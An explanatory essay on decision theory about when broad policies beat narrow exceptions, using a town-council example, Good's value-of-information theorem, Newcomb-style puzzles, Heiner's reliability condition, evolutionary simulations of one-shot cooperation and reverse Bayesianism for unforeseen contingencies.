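# Broad policies and narrow exceptions when future situations, successors and coalitions are uncertain

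## What is a broad policy, what is a narrow exception, and when would the exception win?

In decision theory, a policy assigns an action to each situation an agent might face. The agent, which can be a person, a firm, a government or a computer program, chooses the policy before it knows which situation will arise. An act is a single choice in a single situation. A shop's rule of refunding any item within thirty days is a policy, and a clerk's refund of one kettle is an act. Philosophers, game theorists and lawyers have all written about policies.

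A broad policy treats a wide class of cases alike, including cases that nobody has yet met or described. A narrow exception removes the cases where following the policy looks unprofitable on present knowledge. Exceptions tend to cover settled cases, meaning cases where the agent takes the relevant facts to be fixed, above all who has power over whom. For example, "Keep your promises" is a broad policy, and "except to people who can never find out" is a narrow exception to it. That case is settled only in the promiser's opinion, since the people may find out after all.

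Policies also pass to successors. A successor is whoever later acts in the agent's place, such as a later self, an heir, a new office-holder or a rewritten program. So the person who writes an exception is often not the one who applies it.

### Breadth, firmness and detail

People arguing about rules often confuse three properties that can vary separately. Breadth is how many cases a policy covers. Firmness is how strongly it binds when breaking it looks better. Detail is how many distinctions it makes. A vow to visit one's mother every Sunday is firm and very narrow. A tax code is broad and very detailed. "Be kind to strangers" is broad and has no detail, and most people do not hold to it firmly.

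Legal theorists have mostly argued about how firmly rules should bind. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, contrasts rule-based decision-making with particularistic decision-making, where the judge looks to the case at hand, and concludes that both are compatible with the idea of law. A particularist judge can start from the same rule as a rule-bound colleague but departs from it more readily. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart claimed that nobody can list all the exceptions to a legal rule and that legal rules can still bind. Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, develops a logical framework that reconciles these apparently contradictory claims.

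Adding a narrow exception to a policy makes it less broad but no less firm, as when a shop's notice reads "refunds within thirty days, except sale items". If the notice doesn't mention sale items and a clerk invents the exception at the counter, the policy was less firm than it looked. Much of the praise for having principles is praise for firmness, which gives no reason to leave a well-drafted exception out of a policy when writing it.

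### Two ways for a party to matter

The exceptions that raise the hardest questions concern other parties. The claim that a party "doesn't matter" is ambiguous because a party can matter in two ways. It matters strategically if its later conduct affects the agent's aims, and evaluatively if the agent or the agent's successor values its interests. For example, a landlord matters strategically to a tenant who doesn't care about him, while an unborn great-grandchild, who can't do anything to anyone, may matter a great deal to her family evaluatively.

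The usual argument for an exception is strategic, that the agent loses nothing by excluding a party that can neither help nor hurt it. But if the agent values the party's interests, excluding the party is an immediate loss, whoever holds power later. If the present agent is indifferent to the party but its successor is not, the successor will see the exclusion as a loss from the start.

### A worked example

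Suppose a town council hears every group that its decisions affect. One group has no vote, no money and no allies. Hearing that group is the baseline, worth 0. Refusing to hear it saves the council 1 unit if the group never gains a say over the council. If the group does gain a say, the refusal leaves the council 20 units worse off, after counting the unit it saved.

Write p for the chance of such a reversal. The expected value of the exception is

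(1 − p) × 1 − p × 20 = 1 − 21p,

which is above zero only if p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. At a 1% chance the exception earns 0.79 units on average, and at a 10% chance it loses 1.1. More generally, with a saving of s and a net loss of L, the exception pays when p is below s/(s + L). A loss of 5 would put the threshold near 17%, and a loss of 100 would put it just under 1%.

The 1 and the 20 are assumptions, not measurements. They are useful only for testing arguments for breadth, which have to change either the payoffs or the probability, so one can ask by how much. The figures also treat the group as mattering only strategically. If the council put a value of 0.6 on the harm to the group, the saving would fall to 0.4, the net loss would rise to 20.6, and the threshold would fall to about 1.9%.

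### Why exceptions win when everything goes right

Suppose the council now faces a hundred such groups, five of which will one day have a say over it. Hearing every group yields 0. Refusing every group saves 95 units on the harmless ones and loses 100 on the other five, for a total of −5. A council that can identify those five can hear them, refuse the rest, and gain 95 units, far more than any policy that treats all hundred alike.

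The result does not depend on the numbers. It is an instance of a theorem about free information that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989) also credits L. J. Savage with a demonstration in 1954. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* explains the proof by analogy. A government wants to maximise total net income and has a menu of nationwide tax regimes. Instead of picking one for the whole country, it could apply in each state whichever regime on the menu maximises that state's net income. This tailored scheme yields at least as much in each state as any uniform regime and, because everyone lives in exactly one state, at least as much in total.

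In symbols, let the p's be the cases the agent can tell apart, Cr(p) its confidence that p is the actual one, and EU(a | p) the expected utility of action a in that case. Then

Σ Cr(p) × max EU(a | p) ≥ max Σ Cr(p) × EU(a | p),

with both sums running over the cases and both maxima over the actions. On the left the agent picks the best action for each case and then adds up. On the right it has to pick one action for all of them. The sum of the maxima is never less than the maximum of the sums.

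Good wrote about whether to look before choosing, but his question extends easily to policies. An agent that learns which case it is in and then does what is best there behaves exactly like an agent whose policy contains every profitable exception, while an agent that treats all cases alike gains nothing from looking.

This is the benchmark that any argument for a broad policy has to beat. A policy with every profitable exception does at least as well as any broad one, provided that three things hold:

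1. *Recognition.* The agent tells every case apart, without error and without cost.
2. *Description.* It can describe all the cases in advance, so that a clause can refer to each.
3. *Independence.* Nobody else's conduct depends on the agent's policy or correlates with it.

### What recognition and description demand

Recognizing when an exception applies takes more than good evidence. Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of sixty directions. A glance lets you place the hand to within one position either way. If it points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so you conclude that the hand is probably at an even number, which is wrong. The same error occurs at every position, odd or even. If someone then offers two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins,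 you would rightly decline both before looking. After looking, you would always buy the losing bet.

The problem arises because you receive evidence without being able to tell exactly which evidence you received. (If you could tell, you would work out that the hand was at 53.) Some epistemologists deny that this can happen. Ahmed and Salow do not claim to settle the matter, but they argue that a supposed platitude should not depend on it. This matters for policies in a limited way, because an exception for "harmless parties" is only as good as the agent's understanding of what its own signs of harmlessness indicate.

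The proof also assumes that the agent has a definite probability for everything. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible decision theories for handling them. This limitation is serious for the council. If it can only narrow the chance of a reversal to between 1% and 10%, that range includes values on both sides of 4.8%, so the council cannot use the arithmetic to decide what to do.

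The philosopher Brian Skyrms points out that the proof also assumes the decision maker is certain that he will update properly on what he learns and then choose the best act in light of it. Skyrms accepts both assumptions but wants them made explicit. He gives the example of a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and of a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst option. More ordinary failures would violate the assumptions too. A council that writes a careful exception and hands it to a careless successor is in much the same position.

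The proof relies on an assumption that is easy to miss, that the agent can describe the possible cases in advance. Ahmed and Salow begin, as is standard, with a set of possible worlds and divide it into mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive cases. An agent that cannot list those cases cannot assign the best action to each one, even if it can observe its situation accurately when the time comes.

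### What independence rules out

Independence is the assumption that decision theorists have fought over most, usually by way of two small puzzles.

The older one is the prisoner's dilemma. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker added the prison story. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives each player 2 points if both cooperate (stay silent) and 1 if both defect (confess). If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always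 earns a player one point more than cooperating, but if both defect for that reason, each gets 1 instead of 2.

The other puzzle is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

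Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal consequences are expected to be best. The choice can't change whether the money is in the box, so a CDT agent takes both boxes, reasoning that this gets it $1,000 more either way. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that is the best news about how things will turn out. An EDT agent takes one box, because if the predictor is 99% accurate, a one-boxer can expect $990,000 and a two-boxer $11,000.

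Neither puzzle so far contains an exception, but a variant called Transparent Newcomb does. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a version in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has filled the second if and only if it predicted that you would take it alone on seeing it full. Suppose you see the million. A CDT agent still takes both boxes. An EDT agent now does too, because its choice gives no further evidence about something it can already see. Both theories therefore recommend an exception to the policy of always taking only the second box, at least when the million is visible. At that point, the exception is worth a certain $1,000, but a predictor who foresees it leaves the second box empty. MacDermott and colleagues put the expected winnings of an agent that would make the exception at about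 $11,000, compared with $990,010 for an agent that had bound itself to leave the thousand behind whenever it sees the million.

An updateless agent follows the policy, or mapping from observations to actions, that looked best before it made its present observation. It takes one box in Transparent Newcomb. The idea has several earlier versions, but *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) is an influential statement of it and uses an example known as counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that starts with $100 ends up with $5,050 on average if its policy is to pay, and with $100 if its policy is to refuse. But once the agent has seen heads, it knows that paying will get it nothing.

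MacDermott and colleagues treat updatelessness as separate from the quarrel between causal and evidential reasoning, and the combinations come apart once they add a prisoner's dilemma between two agents running the same source code:

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
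| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

The last column shows that updateless agents do not always cooperate. An updateless CDT agent still defects against its twin, because its policy does not physically cause the twin's policy.

Soares and Fallenstein observe that choosing the best act given one's observations is usually also the best policy. Where the two differ, they argue, an agent that selects policies must do better, since it can always imitate an agent that responds to its observations, but not vice versa. In their example, a blackmailer can release a virus that will cost a trading program $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident, having read the program's code, that it will pay. A policy of refusing blackmail except once the virus is out would save the program $50 million after a release, but the exception also leads the blackmailer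 to release the virus, because he can see from the code that the program will pay.

Defenders of CDT have a reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out. Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and it is no mark against a rational agent that it misses a prize for being irrational. They can even grant that a sensible person would prepare by cultivating a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. For the choice between broad policies and exceptions, that grants quite a lot. If the agent settles its policy before the predictor looks, both camps want the policy without the exception. What they dispute is whether to stick to it with the million in view, and that is a question of firmness. (What a CDT agent would turn itself into if it could rewrite its own code is a harder matter, as is the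 point at which an updateless agent should stop honouring its old standpoint.)

The same puzzles also provide direct counterexamples to Good's theorem. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz (2021) describes a case in which you may look inside the opaque box for free before choosing, and the predictor has allowed for your response to the offer. An EDT agent should decline, because after looking it would take both boxes, as in the transparent version, and the predictor would have left the million out. CDT agents may do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument by Nielsen (2024) that only CDT respects the value of information, but Schwarz also has a case in which a CDT agent rationally leaves a free note unread, so the question is not clearly settled.

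### Which assumption each argument denies

Back at the town council, each reason to hear the powerless group anyway has to find fault with recognition, description or independence.

Recognition fails if the council misjudges which groups are harmless, or if its judgment is correct at first but becomes wrong because a coalition has shifted. A coalition is a set of parties that together can decide an outcome or exclude others. Description fails when an unforeseen contingency arises, which is a situation the council could not describe in advance, as opposed to one it could describe but thought unlikely.

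Independence can fail in several ways, each requiring different evidence. Possible partners may see how the council treats those who cannot respond, and decide not to work with it. Successors may inherit the habit of making exceptions as well as the exceptions themselves, and apply it to people the council cares about or to the council's own former members. Other agents may also reason as the council does, which would make its choice evidence of theirs. Superrationality means choosing as if agents who reason in the same way will make the same choice, and whether it applies outside thought experiments about twins is much disputed.

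If the group matters only strategically, the council should keep its exception unless one or more of these failures is large enough to raise the chance of a reversal above 4.8% or to change the values of 1 and 20.

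## What if the agent misjudges which cases are safe to except?

Suppose the town council stops treating all powerless groups alike. Instead, its clerks assess each group, and the council refuses to hear only those they judge harmless. The clerks will make two kinds of mistake. They will tell the council to hear some groups that would never have gained a say, and each of these loses the council the 1 unit it would have saved by refusing. They will also clear for refusal some groups that later gain a say, and each of these loses the council 20 units. How accurate must the clerks be before the council should take their advice?

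In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), the economist Ronald Heiner assumes that people misread situations and sometimes choose badly even when they have read the situation correctly, whereas economists usually assume that people find the best action in every situation. An extra option can leave an agent like Heiner's worse off, because it will sometimes use the option at the wrong moment. Heiner's *reliability condition* for allowing the option is that the expected gain from using it when conditions are right must exceed the expected loss from using it when they are wrong.

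### The reliability condition

Let p be the chance that conditions are right for the option. Let r be the chance that the agent uses it when they are right, and w the chance that the agent uses it when they are wrong. A right use gains g and a wrong use loses l. The option is worth having only if

p × r × g > (1 − p) × w × l,

or, after dividing both sides by p × w × g,

r/w > (l/g) × (1 − p)/p.

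The left side measures how well the agent tells the two conditions apart, and the right side how well it needs to.

For the council, the extra option is refusing to hear a group. Refusal is the right choice when the group stays harmless, so p is now the chance of *no* reversal, whereas in the earlier example it was the chance of a reversal. If p = 0.9, g = 1 and l = 20, r/w must exceed 20 × 0.1/0.9, or 2.22. Suppose the clerks clear 90% of the harmless groups for refusal (r) but also 50% of the dangerous ones (w). The ratio is then 1.8, and the council loses an average of 0.19 per group by following their advice (0.9 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 20). If the clerks clear only 30% of the dangerous groups, the ratio rises to 3 and the council gains an average of 0.21 per group.

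| How the council decides whom to refuse | r | w | r/w | Groups judged correctly | Average result per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% | −1.10 |
| Weak clerks | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 86% | −0.19 |
| Eager clerks | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 94% | −0.11 |
| Better clerks | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 88% | +0.21 |
| Very cautious clerks | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 19% | +0.07 |
| Perfect clerks | 1 | 0 | no limit | 100% | +0.90 |

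The eager clerks judge 94% of groups correctly and still lose the council money. The very cautious clerks misjudge four groups in five, nearly always by advising a hearing that the council could have skipped, yet they make it a small profit. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether an exception is safe, because the outcome depends on how the mistakes divide between cheap and expensive ones.

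When the council refuses everyone, r and w are both 1, and the condition reduces to the threshold from the earlier example, a chance of reversal below 1/21 (about 4.8%). Clerks help by lowering that chance among the groups the council refuses. With the weak clerks, 5.8% of the refused groups later gain a say, which is still above the threshold. With the better clerks, 3.6% do, which is below it.

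The condition is hardest to meet for exceptions that rarely apply. If an exception suits one case in a hundred, and a wrong use costs only as much as a right use gains, r/w has to exceed 99. Heiner concludes that agents should leave out of their repertoire actions that really would help under rare conditions, and he uses this to explain why behaviour is predictable at all. A perfect optimizer would respond to every small change in its surroundings, and an observer would struggle to see any pattern. People who can't trust themselves to pick the right moment stick to a few rules. (He explains the sluggish response of businesses to infrequent shocks in the same way.)

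If the council also values the harm to the group at 0.6, as in the earlier variation, the required ratio rises from 2.22 to 5.7, and the better clerks would no longer meet it.

Heiner's condition is compatible with Good's theorem that free information never hurts an agent that uses it properly. A council that knows its clerks' error rates can read the weak clerks' report and still hear everyone, in which case the report neither helps nor harms it. The council loses 0.19 when it acts on the report.

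### Mistaking a future colleague for a stranger

In *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, Delton and Krasnow (2014) describe a traveller at an airport who refuses to share a cab with a man in khakis. At a job interview the next day, the traveller discovers that the man is the department chair. The traveller loses the job by avoiding what would have been a small sacrifice even if the two had never met again.

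In laboratory experiments, people who play a game such as the prisoner's dilemma once, anonymously and with a stranger, often cooperate, although they can gain nothing by it. The standard advice is to cooperate with partners you will meet again, with a narrow exception for one-shot encounters, where you should defect. Delton, Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, used the same lopsided stakes to explain why people cooperate anyway. They tested the exception on simulated agents that couldn't be sure which kind of encounter they were in.

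Each simulation ran for 10,000 generations of 500 agents. In every generation the program paired the agents at random and gave each pair either a single round of the prisoner's dilemma or a repeated game of uncertain length. Each agent saw a noisy cue, a number that tended to be higher when the game was repeated. An agent that chose to cooperate played tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. An agent that chose to defect did so in every round. Agents with higher payoffs then tended to leave more offspring, with occasional small mutations.

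| What varied | Values |
|---|---|
| Benefit to the partner of an act that costs 1 | ten values from 1.5 to 10 |
| Average length of a repeated game | 2, 5, 10, 20 or 100 rounds |
| Share of pairs with a one-shot game | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% |
| Overlap between the cues for the two kinds of game | 61.7%, 31.7% or 13.4% |

That makes 750 combinations, and Delton and colleagues ran each four times.

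In one set of simulations, agents judged whether their game was more likely one-shot or repeated as accurately as the cue allowed, and their rate of cooperation under each belief evolved. The rate for one-shot beliefs started near zero, as the standard advice recommends, but selection usually raised it. When half the pairs played one-shot games, the benefit was 3 and the cues overlapped by 31.7%, an agent that believed its game was one-shot was wrong 16% of the time. Under those conditions, agents evolved to cooperate in 87% of the encounters they believed to be one-shot if repeated games lasted five rounds on average, and in 96% if they lasted ten. With the clearest cues and ten rounds, agents still cooperated in 47% of the encounters they believed to be one-shot, although that belief was wrong only 7% of the time.

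A formula in the paper's supplement shows where these numbers come from. A round of mutual cooperation earns each partner 3 − 1 = 2 units, so defecting at the start of a ten-round game forfeits 18 units over the nine later rounds. The agent has a 16% chance of being in such a game. If it is, there is at first an 84% chance that the partner has read its own cue correctly and will cooperate. Cooperating therefore has an expected gain of about 0.16 × 0.84 × 18 = 2.4 units, and the agent gives up 1 unit to do it. With five rounds, defecting forfeits only 8 units and the expected gain is about 1.07, just over the 1 unit given up. As more agents cooperate even when they believe the game is one-shot, the 84% rises, and so does the expected gain. The 47% result is also close to the threshold, since the expected gain with the clearest cues is about 1.12.

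In the other set, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the strength of evidence they needed before treating a game as one-shot could evolve. With the same benefit and the same middling cues, the first generation defected in 84% of the games that really were one-shot and 16% of the repeated ones. Their descendants defected in about 40% of the one-shot games and only 1% of the repeated ones. In Heiner's terms, the ratio between the rates of using the exception in right and wrong cases rose from about 5 to about 40. The agents still used the exception, but only when the evidence was very strong.

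Delton and colleagues describe the evolved cooperation as "irrational", in quotation marks. *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile* (Zimmermann and Efferson, 2017) shows that it matches what an unbiased rational agent would do, which seems right. An agent will cooperate if it multiplies a 16% chance by what is at stake, instead of following the standard advice and rounding the 16% down to zero. The simulations are evidence against making an exception whenever a case is *probably* safe, but they don't rule out exceptions that weigh the probability against the stakes.

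### What if the agent can make amends?

A defector in these simulations keeps defecting for the rest of the game, even when its partner is willing to cooperate. Luke McNally and Colby Tanner objected in a 2011 letter that real people can hesitate at first and cooperate later, and can forgive a partner who stops defecting. If so, treating a long relationship as a one-shot encounter does much less harm than it does in the simulations.

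In *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton and colleagues agreed that the advantage of cooperating first might shrink but maintained that selection would still favour it. They also pointed out that a strategy of defecting first could not represent the behaviour they wanted to explain, people's generosity on the first move with someone new.

The reply's conclusion is too optimistic for its own ten-round example. An agent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates loses a benefit of 3 in one round of retaliation, after which both players cooperate. A 16% chance of losing 3 units is an expected loss of about half a unit, less than the 1 unit the agent gives up by cooperating. An agent that believes the game is one-shot should therefore now defect, where before it should have cooperated. The reply does hold for an agent that is close to undecided about the length of the game,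 because that agent should still lean slightly towards cooperating.

In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, Zefferman (2013) tested the objection by rebuilding the simulations with all 750 combinations and changing the available strategies. With tit-for-tat and permanent defection, he reproduced the original result. When he replaced the permanent defectors with agents that defect only in the first round, one-shot cooperation became less common. He then added two more strategies. One retaliates only after two defections in a row. The other defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, and keeps cooperating until its partner defects, after which it always defects. With these added, one-shot cooperation almost disappeared, and agents evolved to defect in the first round even when they had strong evidence that the game was repeated.

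The reason is that a partner who waits for two defections lets everyone defect once without a response. Zefferman also analyzed the case with no cue, which should be the best case for cooperating with strangers. A population of first-round cooperators is stable against defectors who repent at once in 64% of 250 combinations of benefit, length and share of one-shot games, but in none of them when the two subtler strategies are present.

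Delton and Krasnow replied that their model predicts this result. In Zefferman's last treatment, defecting is the best opening move even if you are certain that the relationship will be long, so you lose nothing by mistaking it for a short one. Their argument applied only where that mistake does a lot of harm. They added that they set out to explain one-shot cooperation given that people reciprocate, not to explain reciprocity itself.

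The reply's logic is right, but it narrows the original claim a good deal. Uncertainty about how long a relationship will last favours treating everyone as a lasting partner when a wrong defection does a lot of harm and is hard to undo, but not by itself. Zefferman's results show how much depends on what the other side does after being wronged. Zimmermann and Efferson find a similar fragility when agents can adjust to new information about how long a relationship will last. A talk abstract on the University of Lausanne's website, *Super-additive cooperation*, reports that repeated interaction alone does not reliably support cooperation when agents can choose how much to give, instead of all or nothing.

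Zefferman thinks that people evolved to learn the norms of whatever group they are born into, since groups can settle into very different habits. Taken as advice, this would favour adapting to local partners over following any fixed rule about strangers. These simulations show what would evolve under given assumptions, but they can't show which account of human generosity is correct. The assumption about making amends matters more than almost anything in the original table.

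The council can apply the same lesson. Suppose a wronged group would accept an apology and a prompt hearing once it gains a say, so that a wrong refusal loses 5 units instead of 20. The required r/w then drops from 2.22 to 0.56. Even a council that has no clerks and refuses everyone now gains 0.4 per group.

### Exceptions that fit the past too well

Delton and colleagues gave the agents in their first set of simulations perfect knowledge of how common one-shot games were. A council has to estimate such frequencies from its records, and it usually drafts an exception by looking for something that past harmless cases had in common. This can lead to what statisticians call overfitting, where a rule captures accidents of the cases used to draft it and so works better on those cases than on new ones.

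Suppose the council's records cover twenty groups, two of which later gained a say. The clerks look for a trait that marks a group as harmless. They test ten traits, such as having a written constitution or meeting on weekdays. Suppose also that every trait is useless for this purpose, because each occurs in half of all groups, independently of the other traits and of which groups later gain a say. The chance that a given trait is missing from both dangerous groups is 1/4, so the chance that at least one of the ten is missing from both is 1 − (3/4)^10, or about 94%. The clerks will very likely be able to report that no group with some trait, such as a written constitution, has ever caused trouble.

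About nine of the eighteen harmless groups will have the trait too. On the old records, an exception for groups with written constitutions would therefore have saved about 9 units without any losses, an average gain of 0.45 per group. On new groups, the trait predicts danger no better than chance, so the council will refuse half the harmless groups and half the dangerous ones, and lose an average of 0.55 per group. The exception looked profitable because the clerks chose it from ten candidates for fitting two cases. A council that adds a clause after every surprise takes the same risk each time.

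Testing only one trait, chosen in advance, removes that problem but leaves the shortage of cases. Suppose the council has refused ten groups with the trait and none has ever gained a say. If the true chance of a reversal were 10%, more than twice the threshold, ten refusals in a row without a reversal would still happen 35% of the time. To rule out a chance above 4.8% with the usual 95% confidence, the council needs about 62 refusals without a reversal. If a wrong refusal would lose 100 units, it needs about 300. The larger the possible loss from an exception, the more such refusals the council needs, and few councils will have refused 300 comparable groups.

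Even a long record can mislead if the cases in it are unfinished. Delton and colleagues observe that an encounter becomes one-shot only in retrospect, when something such as one party's death rules out another meeting. Likewise, the council can't yet count last year's refusal of a group as harmless just because the group has no power today. If reversals tend to take twenty years, almost every refusal will look safe in five years of records.

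The obvious safeguard is to check an exception against cases that weren't used to draft it, but this works only if those cases include enough reversals. If the fresh records contain two dangerous groups, a useless trait has a 1 in 4 chance of passing again because neither group has it. With ten dangerous groups, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. It also helps to have a plausible mechanism by which the trait makes a group safe. For example, moving abroad next month explains why a group will never have a say in the town, but having a written constitution doesn't.

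Broad policies can fit badly too. A rule of hearing everybody ignores differences that may be real, so it loses a little money in every harmless case. The council should usually accept that cost when it has a few dozen records and faces a possible loss of 20, but not when it has thousands of records and the possible loss is 2. The council also has no records of the kinds of case that nobody has met, which is a separate problem from having too few records of familiar kinds.

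### When better information restores the exception

Better information makes an exception more worthwhile by raising r/w. For the council, lowering w from 0.5 to 0.3 turns a loss into a gain. The two results differ by 0.40 per group, but the improvement is worth only 0.21, because a sensible council would have ignored the weak clerks and heard everyone, for a result of 0. Perfect clerks would be worth 0.90 per group, so investigating a group can't be worth more than that to the council.

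The more an agent could lose by wrongly defecting, the better its information must be. In the simulations, an agent facing a willing partner should defect only if the chance of a repeated game, multiplied by the value of the later rounds, is below the cost of cooperating, which is 1. With a benefit of 3 and ten-round games, the chance must be under 1/18, or 5.6%. With a benefit of 10 and hundred-round games, the later rounds are worth 891 units, so the chance must be under about 0.11%, and hardly any evidence about a stranger is that good. With a benefit of 3, five-round games and the clearest cues, a belief that the game is one-shot is wrong 7% of the time and the later rounds are worth 8 units. The expected gain from cooperating is then about half a unit at best, which is less than the cost of 1, so the agent does better by defecting.

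This helps to explain why clearer cues made little difference in Delton and colleagues' results. They report that clearer cues reduced one-shot cooperation, but that differences in clarity accounted for only about 1% of the variation, far less than the length of games or the share of one-shot pairs. Even their clearest cues overlapped by 13.4%, so the finding shows that moderately better information often changes little when the stakes are high. They did not test information good enough to make errors rare.

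Gathering information also takes effort. Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, include this in a similar model. Their agents can follow an intuition that doesn't distinguish one-shot from repeated games, or give up some payoff, in an amount that varies between occasions, to find out which kind they are in. Depending on conditions, selection favours either agents that always defect without deliberating or agents that cooperate by default, deliberate when the lost payoff is small enough, and defect if they find that the game is one-shot. The second type follows a broad policy with an exception that it applies only after checking. This result depends partly on intuition being unable to distinguish the two kinds of game. If intuition can partly distinguish them, selection can also favour agents whose deliberation makes them *more* cooperative.

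The council could copy the second type by hearing every group unless an easy and reliable check shows that a group will never have a say. That would be the best arrangement if nobody else cared how the council decides, but people who see it checking which groups it can safely ignore may trust it less.

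## How can a policy cover situations nobody has yet described?

A town council could keep perfect records for decades and learn nothing from them about a kind of group that does not exist yet. A councillor in 1950 might have planned for a flood even if she thought one unlikely, but she could not have planned for an online petition with 40,000 signatures, because she had no idea such a thing was possible.

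### Unlikely and unforeseen

The council can include an unlikely event in its calculation of expected losses. If it thinks that a reversal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would cause a loss of 20 units, it adds an expected loss of 0.02. An unforeseen contingency adds nothing to the total, as if it were impossible, because the council has not judged how likely it is.

More experience of familiar cases may not help. Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, give the example of a barley farmer who, after several good harvests, believes he knows the best seed and fertiliser. One year the crop comes up deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The farmer had no concept of the fungus and did not know that applying fungicide was something he could do. He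 would probably not have discovered either by planting more barley, so somebody had to tell him. (Innes and colleagues built a program that learns from an expert's advice as well as from its own trials. In simulations it found the best policy even when it started out unaware of things the policy depended on.)

A list of cases gives no guidance when a new kind of case turns up. Suppose the council has a list of groups to hear (churches, trade associations and residents' groups) and groups to refuse (visiting theatre companies). The list doesn't cover online petitioners. The council can easily fix this by ending the list with a default, such as "and hear everyone else". It then keeps its exception for theatre companies and has a broad policy for everything it has not thought of.

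Familiar cases with unforeseen consequences are harder to guard against. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, recount how French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. A default for undescribed cases would not have helped the doctors, because they could describe the beds, the bowls and the ants. They just did not know what the bowls would do. The council's refusal of theatre companies could likewise hurt the council in a way nobody has imagined.

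Broad policies can go wrong like this too. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) uses the story of a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for cobra heads. People bred cobras to collect it, many of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. An enforceable exception for farmed snakes would have improved this broad policy. Whether surprises favour a broad policy therefore depends on which ones are likely and whom they are likely to hurt.

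### Extending beliefs after a surprise

The standard account of learning is Bayesian updating. An agent starts with a list of possibilities and a probability for each. When it learns something, it crosses out the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scales up the rest in proportion. Updating cannot add a possibility to the list or raise a probability that starts at zero. This is a problem for settled cases, because if the council is certain that a group will never have a say, no evidence can change its mind through updating.

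The economists Karni and Vierø published a theory in 2013 of how beliefs might change when the list of possibilities grows. They build the list from the acts an agent could take and the consequences it knows of. Each possibility, which they call a state, specifies the consequence of every act, so two acts and two consequences give 2², or four, states.

Suppose the council has two possible acts, hearing a group or refusing it, and two possible consequences, peace or revenge. Revenge means that the group gains a say and uses it against the council. The council thinks there is a 97% chance that the group will keep the peace whatever the council does, and a 3% chance that the group will take revenge if refused. The council can conceive of a group that takes revenge even after a hearing, but considers that impossible.

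Then the council learns that the regional government can take over its powers, a possibility none of its members had heard of. This third consequence raises the number of states to 3², or nine, of which five are new. In the table, the council is assumed to give the five new states a combined probability of 10%.

| If the council hears the group | If the council refuses | Before the discovery | After |
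|---|---|---|---|
| peace | peace | 97% | 87.3% |
| peace | revenge | 3% | 2.7% |
| revenge | peace | 0% | 0% |
| revenge | revenge | 0% | 0% |
| the five states with a takeover | | not on the list | 10% |

The old states all lose the same fraction of their probability to the new ones, so the odds between peace and revenge are still 97 to 3. Karni and Vierø call this "reverse Bayesianism" because the old probabilities shrink to make room for new states, whereas ordinary updating rules some states out and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Their theory also covers an agent who discovers that something it had thought impossible can happen, as the council would if a group it had heard took revenge anyway. Probability again moves in proportion from the states the agent already thought possible.

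Discovering a new act instead splits each existing state. If the council finds out that it could hear groups by letter, there are three acts and two consequences, which makes 2³, or eight, states. Each of the four old states becomes two, one for each consequence a hearing by letter could have, and these two divide the old state's probability between them.

The main assumption behind these results is that if two acts would turn out the same in every new state, the agent ranks them as it did before the discovery. Another is that the agent's attitude to risk does not change. In a follow-up, Karni and Vierø quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 complaint that in consumer theory, even a complete record of someone's preferences among the old goods is no guide to their preferences once a new good appears. Lancaster thought a theory that wasted so much information was remarkably empty. Under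 reverse Bayesianism, by contrast, risk attitudes and the relative likelihoods of the old events carry over.

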